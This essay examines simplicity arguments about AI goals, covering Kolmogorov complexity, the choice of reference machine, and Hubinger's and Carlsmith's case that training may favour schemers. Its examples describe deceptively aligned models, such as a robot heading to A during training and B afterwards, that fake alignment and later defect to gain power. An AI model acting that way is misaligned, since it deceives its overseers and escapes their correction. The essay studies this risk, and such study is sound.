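# The description length of AI goals: the choice of reference machine and what is short for a transformer

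## What does it mean to measure the length of a goal?

The description length of a thing is the number of bits in its shortest description in a stated language. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov founded independently in the 1960s, and is usually applied to strings of digits. Researchers in AI safety have borrowed it to predict what kind of goal an AI system ends up with after training. They argue, roughly, that training favours the simplest system among those that perform well. Some harmful goals may take fewer bits to write down than the intended goal, which is the one the developers want the system to have, such as following instructions helpfully and honestly. If so, training may favour a harmful goal.

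### Programs as descriptions

Everyday phrases often make poor descriptions because they don't identify a single thing. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) contrasts "one thousand 9s in a row", which fits exactly one number, with "a random thousand digit number", which fits a great many. A complete description must let a mechanical procedure rebuild the thing without further help, which makes the description a program.

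The standard mechanical procedure is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can imitate any other once it receives a description of it, much as one laptop can run all sorts of software. To measure length, one first fixes a universal machine U, called the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is then the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U output x:

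K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing a programming language.

The Python line `print("0"*1000000)` outputs a string of a million zeros and has only 18 characters, or 144 bits at eight bits each. A record of a million coin tosses, written as 0 for tails and 1 for heads, almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are few short programs. According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, at most a fraction 2^(m−n) of all strings of n bits have a complexity of m or less. There is therefore at most a 2^(−100) chance that the shortest program for the record is even 100 bits shorter than the record itself. For nearly every such record, the best program is an instruction to print followed by the whole record, which comes to slightly more than a million bits.

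No algorithm computes K in general. Gács explains in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* that one can compute better and better upper estimates but cannot know when to stop. A known program for an object shows that the object's description length is at most the length of that program, but a shorter one may still turn up. This is one reason claims about the lengths of goals rest on argument and rough estimates.

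K is defined for strings, but Rathmanner and Hutter note that it extends to functions, provided the machine outputs some binary representation of them. A goal can be treated as a function that scores outcomes. For the goal of collecting gold coins, the function gives a higher score to a world in which the system holds more of them. The length of the goal is then the length of the shortest program for that function. The program has to recognise a gold coin, so it must contain a concept of a coin if it cannot call on a ready-made one.

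The conditional description length K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine receives y as an extra input. A second copy of the coin-toss record takes a million bits to describe from scratch but only a few bits given the first copy, because "copy the input" is a short program. Similarly, K(g | w) is the number of bits needed to specify a goal g given w, which could be a trained model. If g involves gold coins and w contains a usable concept of a gold coin, K(g | w) can be tiny even when K(g) is large.

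The simplicity prior turns description lengths into probabilities. A prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses before any evidence arrives, and this one gives a hypothesis of length K bits a weight of about 2^(−K). One justification is that if the reference machine is fed random coin flips as its program, the chance that the first K flips spell out a particular K-bit program is 2^(−K). Each further bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. Gács shows that the weights add up to no more than 1, provided that no valid program is the beginning of another, and he describes prediction with such weights as a mathematical form of Occam's razor.

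### What training does to a transformer

The AI systems at issue are mostly transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists. Within each layer, a step called attention moves information between positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network transforms the list at each position separately. Both steps add their results to the lists they received. After the last layer, the network converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. The computation depends on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers (often billions of them) that the layers use in their sums. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the intermediate numbers, called activations, change with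 the input.

The network's weights start out random. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and gradient descent repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The network learns a great deal about the world in the process, including concepts, and this learned content is usually called its world model. Fine-tuning then continues the training on far less data. Developers may show the network examples of good answers, or they may use reinforcement learning, in which the network produces answers, people or an automatic grader score them, and gradient descent makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) takes pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback as its baseline case.

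Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data equally well but produce different behaviour on other inputs. Inductive bias is whatever makes a training process prefer one of these settings. Hubinger's edited talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) gives the example of a network that learns to separate blue figures of one shape from red figures of another. The network could score perfectly by sorting on either colour or shape. Swapping the colours shows that it learned to sort by colour.

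### Schemers and why their goals might be short

A schemer is a model that performs well in training as a means to a different, longer-term goal of its own. Carlsmith's definition is a little narrower: the model understands the process that trains it, aims at a high reward, and does so in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He reprints a toy example from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others, in which the developers train a robot to go to place A although its own long-term goal is to be at place B. The robot goes to A for as long as training continues, since going to B would lead training to alter its goal. Once training is over, it goes to B. (Hubinger's word for such a model is "deceptively aligned".)

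During training, a capable schemer behaves just like a model with the intended goal. Hubinger concludes that we have to look at inductive bias to guess which of the two models training will produce, and he considers two pictures of that bias. In the first, the result depends heavily on the route a particular training run takes. In the second, which he calls low path dependence, similar runs all converge on essentially the same solution, the simplest one that fits the data. Description length matters in this second picture. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards it but considered both plausible.

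By simplicity Hubinger means the length of the code one would need to write down the algorithm that the weights carry out. To compare models on this measure he divides each into a world model, an optimisation procedure (the machinery that works out how to reach a goal) and the goal itself, which he calls the mesa-objective:

length of model ≈ length of world model + length of optimisation procedure + length of goal

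He then assumes training so varied and demanding that every model that survives it understands both the world and what the developers want. These models all need much the same world model and planning machinery, so those two terms cancel in any comparison, and the whole difference in length comes from the goal.

Three classes of model could pass such training. Hubinger borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, in which God looks for people who will follow the Bible.

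Models in the first class have the goal built in. The class is represented by Christ, who wants what God wants because he has the same values from the start. A model of this class has to carry a full specification of the training objective in its weights, as a separate piece of code, so the objective's full complexity adds to the model's description length.

The second class has a pointer, a component that makes an already learned concept serve as the goal. The example is Martin Luther, who sets out to discover what the Bible asks and then does it. Since the content is already in the world model, only the pointer adds to the length of the goal. Hubinger compares a duckling that takes the first thing it sees for its mother, a simple rule that fails when the first thing it sees is a human. Similarly, a pointer to "whatever this person says" and a pointer to "whatever this computer has stored"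 may agree through most of training but differ in some awkward test. The length to measure is therefore that of the simplest pointer that picks out the correct target every time.

The third class is schemers, represented by Blaise Pascal, who follows the Bible because he fears hell and would rather be doing something else. A schemer's goal can be paperclips, stamps or gold coins, as long as it is long-term. A model with any such goal, if it understands its situation, can work out that performing well now serves that goal later. It uses its world model, which the other two classes also need, to find out what the training process rewards. Because the goal itself doesn't have to include anything about the training objective, training can settle on the shortest long-term goal there is. Hubinger adds that the description length of the first two classes grows with the complexity of the training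 objective, while a schemer's stays essentially fixed, so the schemer should be shorter when the objective is complex enough.

A listener at the talk objected that the schemer must be the more complex model, because it has to keep track of its own goal and also work out what the trainers want. Hubinger replied that this extra work adds computation but doesn't lengthen the model's description. The schemer works out the right behaviour in its activations on each input, so its weights don't need to store the result. He grants that this makes schemers slower, and that a training process that strongly favoured fast algorithms would make them less likely. He doubts that developers will want such a preference, because the smallest networks that can fit their training data tend to generalise badly.

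Under a simplicity prior, the difference in length determines the odds. Hubinger says that if the non-schemer is ten bits longer, modest measures might overcome the difference, but that 10,000 bits could require a fundamental change in how training works. Ten bits gives odds of about a thousand to one in the schemer's favor, while 10,000 bits gives odds of a number with more than 3,000 digits to one. Hubinger does not claim to know which is closer, and Carlsmith suspects that the schemer's simplicity advantage is small.

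Hubinger also simplifies the calculation by letting the shortest goal in each class stand for the whole class. Longer goals have less weight, but there can be many of them. For example, 1,024 goals that are each ten bits longer than the shortest have the same total weight as the shortest. Hubinger's first pass at the argument counted models instead of measuring them. In that count, there is essentially one Christ, there are several Luthers, and there are a great many Pascals, since a Pascal can care about anything. Counting and measuring are different arguments, but they support the same conclusion in his account.

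Whether the first two terms cancel is more doubtful. Carlsmith observes that a schemer has to reason about why reward is useful and when to defect, and that a network might need extra parameters for this, which would make the schemer's planning machinery longer too. Hubinger himself presents the three-part model only as a convenient picture and does not necessarily expect real networks to look like it.

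Carlsmith also struggles to distinguish a built-in goal from a pointer, since a gold coin is itself something in the world model. In comments that Carlsmith prints, Hubinger answers that he includes the built-in class mainly for teaching purposes, because he thinks goals will nearly always be pointers to concepts. He wants to compare a schemer's goal with a pointer to something like human approval. He says he leaves out the model that simply has the intended goal because including it would mean comparing the simplicity of what developers intend with that of what their training rewards. This narrows the 2022 argument considerably. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that a schemer's goal is shorter than a pointer to what training rewards, and does not settle the length of the intended goal.

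All of these comparisons presuppose a language. Hubinger speaks of the length of the code without naming one, and Carlsmith points out that anyone who rewrites a network's algorithm as code has to pick a programming language first. The choice matters even for strings of zeros and ones. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts a "natural" universal machine, on which a string of all zeros is simpler than a string of zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" machine on which the order is reversed. A theorem limits how much a change of machine can alter any length, but the limit is a constant that depends on the machines. "Gold coins, for ever" and "Do what the developers mean" are about equally brief in English because English already has words for the concepts in them. On a bare Turing machine, which has no such vocabulary, both would be far longer, and nobody has worked out by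 how much. Anyone who claims that one of these goals is shorter than the other therefore has to specify the language.

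## Can the choice of language decide which goal is shorter?

The choice of language can decide which goal is shorter if the difference in length between the two goals is small compared with the number of bits needed to translate from one language to the other. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff and Kolmogorov each proved, bounds that number by a constant, so authors often leave the reference machine unnamed and treat lengths as absolute. Carlsmith mentions this habit in *Simplicity arguments* and adds that it isn't clear to him when such constants matter, for schemers or in general. They probably do matter for schemers, because translation between even very small languages can take hundreds of bits, while he estimates that two goals differ by at most fifty.

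### The invariance theorem

A universal reference machine U can imitate any other reference machine V. For each V there is a fixed string t such that, when U receives t followed by any program p, it outputs whatever V outputs on p alone. Solomonoff called this string "translation instructions" (quoted in Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025, *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*). Programmers would call it an interpreter.

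Let c_UV be the length of t in bits. The theorem is that for every string x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c_UV

To prove it, let p be the shortest program that makes V output x, which has length K_V(x). If U receives t followed by p, it outputs x too. This combined program has length c_UV + K_V(x), and the shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that. The string t doesn't depend on x, so c_UV is the same whether x is a ten-digit number or an encyclopedia.

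U also has to detect where t ends and p begins. Gács solves this by spacing out the interpreter's code. He writes a 0 after every bit except the last, which gets a 1, so 101 becomes 100011. U then reads the bits in pairs until it reaches a pair that ends in 1. The spacing doubles the length of the code, so his constant is twice the length of the interpreter.

Swapping U and V gives a second inequality, K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c_VU. Its constant may be quite different from the first, because the program needed to simulate V on U may be much shorter than the one needed to simulate U on V.

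Gács also proves the theorem for conditional description lengths, with a constant that doesn't depend on the extra input. This matters for goals because arguments about schemers usually concern K(g | w), the length of a goal given a trained model. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the choice of machine stops mattering when both machines are given the same trained model. If K(g | w) is 20 bits on one machine and the translation constant is 300, the theorem allows any length up to 320 bits on the other.

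### From one length to a comparison

Let h be the goal of maximising hydrogen and i the intended goal, here following the user's intent. The gap between them on U is

D_U = K_U(i) − K_U(h)

which is positive when hydrogen is the shorter goal. Moving to V changes the gap by

D_V − D_U = [K_V(i) − K_U(i)] − [K_V(h) − K_U(h)]

By the theorem, the first bracket is at most c_VU and the second is at least −c_UV. The gap can therefore grow by at most c_UV + c_VU, and the same reasoning with the brackets exchanged shows that it can shrink by at most as much:

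|D_V − D_U| ≤ c_UV + c_VU

The two constants add because moving from U to V can lengthen one goal's description and shorten the other's. If the gap on U exceeds the sum of the constants, the goal that is shorter on U is also shorter on V. If the gap is smaller, the theorem doesn't determine which goal is shorter on V.

The following example is invented, except for the hydrogen goal, which Carlsmith uses as a stand-in for the simplest long-term goal a model with a detailed world model could have. He adds that people find "threat" a simple concept but not "hydrogen", plausibly because threats mattered far more to our ancestors. Suppose that language A has a vocabulary suited to physics and language B has one suited to conversation.

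| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| "Maximise hydrogen" | 10 bits | 40 bits |
| "Follow the user's intent" | 60 bits | 12 bits |
| Shorter goal | hydrogen, by 50 bits | intent, by 28 bits |
| Odds under the simplicity prior | 2^50 to 1 for hydrogen | 2^28 to 1 for intent |

In language A, the odds are about a quadrillion to one in favor of hydrogen being the model's goal. In language B, they are about 268 million to one in favor of the goal being to follow the user's intent. Two researchers who agreed on everything except the language would be nearly certain of opposite predictions.

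Suppose also that a translator between A and B takes 300 bits in either direction. The hydrogen goal is 30 bits longer in B than in A, and the intent goal is 48 bits longer in A than in B. Both differences are well below 300 bits, so the table is consistent with the theorem. The gap between the two goals' lengths changes by 78 bits from one language to the other, while the limit under the theorem is 600.

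Comparing classes of goals by their shortest members, as in Hubinger's calculation, doesn't remove the dependence on language, and the same bound holds. The shortest goal in a class on U is at most c_VU bits longer on V, so the shortest goal in that class on V, which may be a different one, is also at most c_VU bits longer.

Bauwens and colleagues call a result robust if it stays true when every length changes by some bounded amount. Many standard theorems are robust. For example, the theorem that describing two strings together takes little more than describing each separately is robust because it allows for an error that grows with the length of the strings. "This goal is shorter than that one" is not robust unless the gap is too large for such changes to close. Some properties have no robust version. Every shortest program has an even length on some universal machines, for instance, and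 an odd length on others.

### A language made to order

Anyone can build a universal machine on which a chosen goal is as short as a description can be. Start with any universal machine U and any goal g. Define V by two rules:

1. If the program is the single bit 1, output g.
2. If the program begins with 0, run the rest of it on U.

On V, the goal g is one bit long. Everything else is one bit longer than on U because of the leading 0. V is still universal, since it can do anything U can, and the invariance theorem still holds between them. Gács notes that for every string there is a machine, just as legitimate under the theorem, that outputs the string when its program is empty, which gives the string a complexity of zero.

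The bits saved on g are added to the translation constant. A translator that runs V's programs on U must contain a description of g, because it has to produce g when given the program 1. By the theorem, K_U(g) is at most K_V(g) + c_UV. Since K_V(g) is one bit, c_UV must be at least 999,999 if g takes a million bits on U.

A designer can shorten one goal's description without changing any other length by adapting a construction from Bauwens and colleagues. They show that on a suitable machine no shortest program begins with a very long run of zeros. When d is large, a program that begins with d zeros can be replaced by a shorter one that records the number d, which takes far fewer than d bits, and produces the same output. Programs that begin this way are therefore never the shortest for any output, so a designer can give them new outputs without lengthening any description. Bauwens and colleagues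 use them to let the machine imitate every other machine. A designer who wanted to favour a goal could instead make the string of d zeros output that goal, which would reduce its description length to at most d bits.

Such machines are contrived, and one could reasonably object that nobody would choose one in good faith. Gács says that we don't want too much information "to be hidden in the decoder", and that limiting the size of the machine's table of rules also limits the translation constants. Such a limit excludes a machine with a million-bit goal built in, but someone still has to choose the limit, and attempts to single out a neutral machine have also had problems.

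The objection is also weaker for neural networks than for mathematics. A pretrained network's concepts come from its training data, and nobody picks them to be neutral. The network may well have some goals more or less built in, as V does, and this could favour either side.

### How large are real translation constants?

In a 1965 passage that Bauwens and colleagues translate, Kolmogorov doubts that anyone can single out one machine without being arbitrary, but he guesses that the constant between reasonable candidates would be "hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands of bits". He concludes that the complexity of *War and Peace* is well defined for practical purposes. The novel has roughly three million characters. Even at one bit of information per character, a difference of 300 bits would be 0.01% of the total.

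For very small languages, one can check this guess against actual programs. John Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* describes a language he invented in 2004 to make Kolmogorov complexity concrete. It is a binary form of the lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function, and it has only three constructions. The bits 00 begin the definition of a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a run of 1s that ends in a 0 refers to a variable. The function that returns its input unchanged is 0010. A universal machine written in this language takes 232 bits (29 bytes), which the paper prints in full.

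Programs in the language can be very short. One of 167 bits generates the prime numbers, and one of 55 bits outputs a string of 65,536 ones. The compression programs gzip and bzip2 need 344 and 352 bits for the same string. They aren't universal machines, but the comparison illustrates how much the description length of even a very regular object can depend on the scheme used to describe it.

Tromp explains the translation constant as the length of an interpreter. For example, he has written an 829-bit interpreter for Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward programming language with eight instructions, in a version of binary lambda calculus that works with bytes. Anything described in Brainfuck therefore has a description in that version that is at most 829 bits longer. He leaves the interpreter in the opposite direction as an exercise, so the constant for that direction is unknown. For binary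 lambda calculus and a close relative, combinatory logic, both constants have known upper bounds, 130 bits one way and 617 the other. Switching between those two languages could therefore change the difference in length between two goals by up to 747 bits.

Kolmogorov's guess holds up well here, but these figures are upper bounds. An 829-bit interpreter works for every program, including those that suit the other language best. For two particular goals, switching between two small languages might change both lengths by similar amounts, leaving the gap between the goals almost the same. The theorem limits how much lengths in two languages can differ, but there is no comparable result for the typical difference.

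These figures can also support the view that schemers' goals are simpler. With no world model to draw on, a program for "follow the user's intent" has to define people, wishes and requests, while a program for "maximise hydrogen" needs some physics. If the difference were a million bits, the hundreds of bits needed to translate between languages could not reverse it, and maximising hydrogen would be the shorter goal in every small language. A large difference is quite plausible, though nobody has calculated it.

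This defence has two weaknesses. First, Kolmogorov was thinking of small, general-purpose languages, and a language with a ready-made word for the user's intent is not one of them. If the concept takes a million bits to define from scratch, a translator that lets a bare machine run programs in the richer language must include that definition, so the constant is about a million bits or more. A pretrained network is much closer to the richer language than to a bare machine. Second, people who make simplicity arguments don't usually measure goals from scratch. They ask what a goal adds to a model that already understands the world, and these description lengths are far smaller.

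### How many bits separate two goals?

Carlsmith makes two rough estimates. He counts the parameters (weights) that a network uses so that he doesn't have to rewrite the network's algorithm in an arbitrary programming language.

Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept such as honesty. He assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them, or ten billion, for concepts as complex as honesty. If the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, each uses at most a million parameters on average. He regards 10,000 as conservative and notes that Webster's unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words. (With 500,000 concepts, the average would be at most 20,000 parameters.) Even if a schemer's goal needed only one parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal would save at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model.

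The division gives an average, and honesty could take more parameters to represent than the average concept. Concepts may also share parameters, so it isn't clear how many to count for a single concept. But the figure matters less than it seems to, as Carlsmith himself says, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty in its world model. The comparison should only include the extra parameters needed to make a concept serve as the goal.

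He thinks this extra length is probably very small. For example, he compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may well be harder to learn, but once a model has learned both concepts, a pointer to either one amounts to "go for that", and it isn't obvious why one pointer should be longer than the other.

The lengths could differ if the model kept its concepts in a database, with those that take the fewest parameters to represent first. Carlsmith credits the database image to Daniel Kokotajlo. Pleasure might take 23 parameters and sit at location 15, while *wabi-sabi* might take 10,000 and sit at location 125,355. The pointer to a concept would be its location number. In binary, 15 has four digits and 125,355 has seventeen, so pleasure would be 13 bits shorter as a goal.

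Carlsmith uses the same picture for what he thinks is probably the best version of the simplicity argument. Suppose the developers' specified goal is at location 12,634 and reward is at location 35,364. If any goal that would motivate scheming is among the first hundred locations, training can find a shorter pointer by producing a schemer. The number 12,634 takes 14 binary digits and numbers up to 100 take at most seven, so the schemer's pointer is at least seven bits shorter. This gives the schemer an advantage of at least 128 to 1 under the simplicity prior.

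The order of the database plays the role of the reference machine here. If the specified goal is moved to location 3, the advantage may disappear, even though the stored information is the same. Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on this picture at all. It assumes a particular way of storing and retrieving concepts, and doesn't explain why a concept that takes little space to store should also be easy to look up.

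One version of the argument doesn't need a particular order. Imagine a million concepts in random order, of which a thousand would lead to scheming and one is the intended goal. The chance that the intended goal comes before all thousand is 1 in 1,001, so in most orders a concept that leads to scheming comes before it. This is close to Hubinger's count of models, and it depends on the order being random. Carlsmith suggests that concepts which were prominent in training might be simpler for the model to pursue, and the specified goal and reward are both prominent. If so, random order is a poor guide to which goal comes first, though it could still be a schemer's.

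Carlsmith's second estimate limits the length of the pointer. Suppose the model has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals, about a quadrillion. A string of 50 bits is enough to identify any one of them, so an efficient scheme needs no more than 50 bits on average. If the simplest goal of a non-schemer has a pointer of average length, and each bit takes one parameter, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

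This estimate assumes a generous number of concepts, about a thousand times the number of parameters. With 500,000 concepts the pointer would need 19 bits, and with 10,000 it would need 14. The saving could also be zero, because if the model gave every concept a 50-bit string, no goal would have a shorter pointer than any other.

All of these differences are smaller than both the 829 bits of Tromp's interpreter and the hundreds of bits by which Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ. Once we take the world model as given, we can't use the invariance theorem to determine which goal is shorter.

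### Is fifty bits a small difference?

Carlsmith concludes that the differences are small, and his estimate of 50 parameters out of a trillion is a negligible share of the model's capacity. Under the simplicity prior, however, a difference of 50 bits gives odds of 2^50 to 1 in favor of the shorter goal, regardless of the model's total size.

Which of these descriptions applies depends on how training selects among models. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to assume that training picks a model with probability proportional to its simplicity, which Carlsmith doesn't take for granted. The reason for a simplicity bias that he finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for other work that earns reward. On that account, the benefit of a shorter goal is the extra reward the model can earn by using the spare parameters. Fifty extra parameters will hardly improve a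 model with a trillion, and other influences could easily outweigh any slight preference for the schemer. If this is how the bias works, Carlsmith is right to call the difference small.

Intermediate cases are possible too. Suppose, for example, that training gives a model of length K a weight of 2^(−sK), where s measures how strongly training favours short descriptions. With s = 1, this is the simplicity prior.

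| Strength s | Odds from a 50-bit difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10^15 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 32 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 to 1 |

We therefore can't infer much about the chance of scheming from a claim that a schemer's goal is 50 bits shorter unless we also know something like s. A preference for short descriptions in one language can be a preference for long ones in another, so a value of s is meaningful only relative to the language used to measure K.

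Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that training selects for simple goals as strongly as the simplicity prior implies. If the selection were very strong and the route training took didn't matter, we should expect a model to end up with the simplest possible long-term goal, even one unrelated to its training. A model trained only to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, and notes that the usual stories about schemers involve goals closer to the training, such as getting gold for all time.

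Selection this strong could also remove the motive for scheming. Suppose a schemer's goal isn't the simplest available, and the model knows training will keep replacing it with simpler ones. Performing well won't preserve the goal, so the model may have no reason to scheme. Hubinger replies that the model can't be sure of this, and should perform well in case training favours exactly its kind of model. Carlsmith isn't persuaded that this argument works for a model that can tell its goal isn't the simplest.

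### Why more training data need not help

In ordinary prediction the choice of reference machine matters less and less as data accumulate. By Bayes's rule, the odds between two hypotheses after some data are

odds after the data = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Changing the reference machine alters the prior odds by a limited factor, while the likelihood ratio can grow without limit.

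Suppose a source produces a string of zeros, and we compare the hypothesis that it always produces zeros with the hypothesis that it tosses a fair coin. Suppose also that an unfortunate choice of machine makes the first hypothesis 300 bits longer than the second. Each new zero is certain under the first hypothesis and has a probability of one half under the second, so it doubles the odds in favour of the first. After 300 zeros the odds are even. After 1,000 they are 2^700 to 1 for the correct hypothesis, so the choice of machine no longer matters.

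Gács describes a far more general result. If an algorithm can compute the true probabilities, predictions based on the universal prior converge to them with probability 1. His example is a sequence in which digits of π alternate with random digits. The predictor eventually assigns a probability close to 1 to the correct digit of π and close to one tenth to each possible random digit. The result holds for every universal machine. The abstract of *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* cites convergence with more data as a response to the worry that the prior depends on the machine.

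The response doesn't apply to schemers. Here the two hypotheses are that the model has the intended goal and that it has some other long-term goal, and the data are its behaviour in training. A capable schemer behaves in training just as a model with the intended goal would, so each training example is equally probable under both hypotheses, and the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many examples there are. The odds after training therefore equal the prior odds, which in the invented example were 2^50 to 1 for hydrogen in language A and 2^28 to 1 for the user's intent in language B.

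This doesn't contradict the convergence result, which concerns predictions along a single stream of data. As long as the two goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation in the stream, predictors that use A and B can make the same predictions while disagreeing completely about the goal. Their predictions first differ when the model faces a situation in which the goals lead to different actions, such as a real opportunity to take power. Long-run convergence gives little protection if that first situation is the dangerous one.

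The choice of language can decide the outcome only if the schemer performs almost exactly as well as the model that developers want, so that the likelihood ratio is very close to 1. Suppose that training updates the odds by Bayes's rule, which is an assumption about gradient descent, and that a schemer gives the rewarded answer 0.1% less often than a model with the intended goal, perhaps because its extra reasoning sometimes goes wrong. If training keeps rewarding the correct answer, each example then shifts the odds against the schemer by about 0.0014 bits. About 35,000 examples would cancel a 50-bit advantage, and about 416,000 would cancel the full 600 bits that two 300-bit translators allow.

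## Is there a neutral language to measure in?

There is probably no neutral language to measure in. A neutral reference machine would settle the disagreement between languages A and B, since everyone could count the bits on it. Mathematicians have looked for one since the 1960s, but every proposal so far has either failed or depended on an earlier choice that is just as arbitrary. The most ambitious attempt also produced a fairly general reason to expect the others to fail.

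### Letting machines rank one another

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* begins with an ordinary universal machine and an odd one that has a string of a million random bits built in, much as the made-to-order machine V has a goal built in. The odd machine needs one extra bit, a leading 1, to emulate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to emulate the odd one. Müller suggests that unnatural machines are generally hard to emulate, so one could rank machines by how often others end up emulating them.

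He turns this into a random walk among universal machines. At each step, the current machine C reads the first bit of its program. It then runs the rest as some machine D would run a whole program, so the walk moves to D. The odd machine, for example, becomes the ordinary one after reading a 1. At least one of the two possible bits always leads to a universal machine. If both do, a coin toss picks the bit.

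If the share of time such a walk spends at each machine approaches a fixed value, wherever the walk started, these values are called the stationary distribution. Natural machines would have large shares and odd ones tiny shares. One could then average the probability of a string over all machines, weighted by their shares, and get a description length that doesn't depend on any single machine.

Müller proves that the set of all universal machines has no stationary distribution. He constructs an endless sequence of machines M1, M2, M3 and so on, in which the machine numbered i reads i bits. If all of them are zeros, it turns into a fixed universal machine. Otherwise it turns into the next machine in the sequence. Every machine in the sequence is universal, because the right number of zeros leads to a universal machine, but long runs of zeros are rare. The chance that a walk at M1 stays in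 the sequence for ever is

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.289

This walk has no stationary distribution. If it had one, it would be certain to return to any machine it had visited, but it has at least a 29% chance of leaving M1 and never coming back. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus because each machine mostly emulates slightly altered copies of itself.

Müller's walk penalises machines that are hard to emulate, but not machines that are bad at emulating others. Some changes to the walk's probabilities get round his virus, but Jacob Steinhardt and János Kramár showed that no choice of probabilities for moves between these machines gives a stationary distribution if it treats alike any machines that differ only in how they label their outputs. Without that condition it is easy to get a ranking. For example, the walk could return to a favourite machine half the time,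 but that machine would then rank highly only because somebody chose it.

### Renaming the outputs

Müller's second proof also relies on labels. If we rename the outputs of any universal machine by a computable one-to-one rule, such as swapping 0s and 1s, we get another universal machine with the same place in the network of emulations. A stationary distribution must therefore give a string the same probability as all its renamed versions. There are infinitely many of these, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so each must be zero.

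The same trick works on goals. Let h and i again be the hydrogen goal and the user's intent, each encoded as a string. Take any machine U on which hydrogen is 50 bits shorter, and let V be the machine that runs U and then swaps h and i whenever either comes out. Every program for one goal on U is a program for the other goal on V, so

K_V(h) = K_U(i) and K_V(i) = K_U(h)

On V, the user's intent is shorter by exactly 50 bits. For every machine on which one of the goals is shorter, there is another on which the other goal is shorter by the same amount. The swap built into V doesn't show that V is less natural than U, because applying the swap to V gives U back, so someone who started with V would say that U has the swap built in.

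Müller's method does work for some restricted sets of machines. In his example, one picks a string u of at least two bits and a universal machine U, then alters every machine so that it resets to U whenever u appears in its program. A random program contains u repeatedly, so the walk keeps returning to U and has a stationary distribution. The resulting ranking is less arbitrary than using a single machine, but it still depends on the choice of u and U. Renaming the outputs of every machine in such a set produces another set that works equally well, so no set can be singled out as the natural one.

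Müller concludes that any attempt to get rid of the translation constant will run into the same ambiguity. He has proved this only for his own construction, but the reason seems to apply more widely. In his example, one must write down the state of a box of gas as a string before measuring its complexity. One could list the particles' positions before their velocities or after them, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either order. A goal also has to be encoded as a string before anyone can measure its complexity.

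### Stricter requirements

Another approach is to set stricter requirements for the reference machine. Kolmogorov required only that it be optimal, which means that its description lengths exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant. Solomonoff's stronger condition, universality, requires translation instructions for every other machine. An optimal machine that accepts only programs of even length isn't universal. But the stronger condition doesn't narrow the possible description lengths. Bauwens and colleagues show that for every optimal machine there is a universal one that gives every string exactly the same description length. They prove the same for conditional description lengths, though one technical variant remains open.

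Leonid Levin and Gregory Chaitin each proposed a particular language, Chaitin's based on the programming language LISP, but according to Bauwens and colleagues nobody else has made essential use of either. Levin also wrote that where complexity appears in an exponent, only a constant of some tens of bits is acceptable in practice. The simplicity prior, 2^(−K), has complexity in its exponent. Levin would have liked natural machines to differ by only a few bits, but he thought this would take a very explicit idea of "naturalness", which is hard to find.

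In complexity theory, the choice of machine can even change the answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose an algorithm can look up whether any given string is random, meaning that its shortest program is at least as long as the string itself. The choice of universal machine determines whether the algorithm can then solve the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops) in polynomial time. Earlier work found a universal machine for which it can, and Milovanov (2026), in *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, constructs one for which it can't. His machine runs an ordinary machine on programs that begin with a certain number of zeros, and uses programs that begin with 1 to make every polynomial-time algorithm fail. It is as contrived as V, so the result doesn't imply that ordinary programming languages would give different answers. If the algorithm may take longer,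 it can solve the halting problem on every universal machine, by an older theorem.

### The smallest or most ordinary machine

People who reason about simplicity usually have in mind something like Python, or a machine with very few rules. One could make this a requirement by admitting only machines that have short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, object that this only shifts the choice to that of the standard machine.

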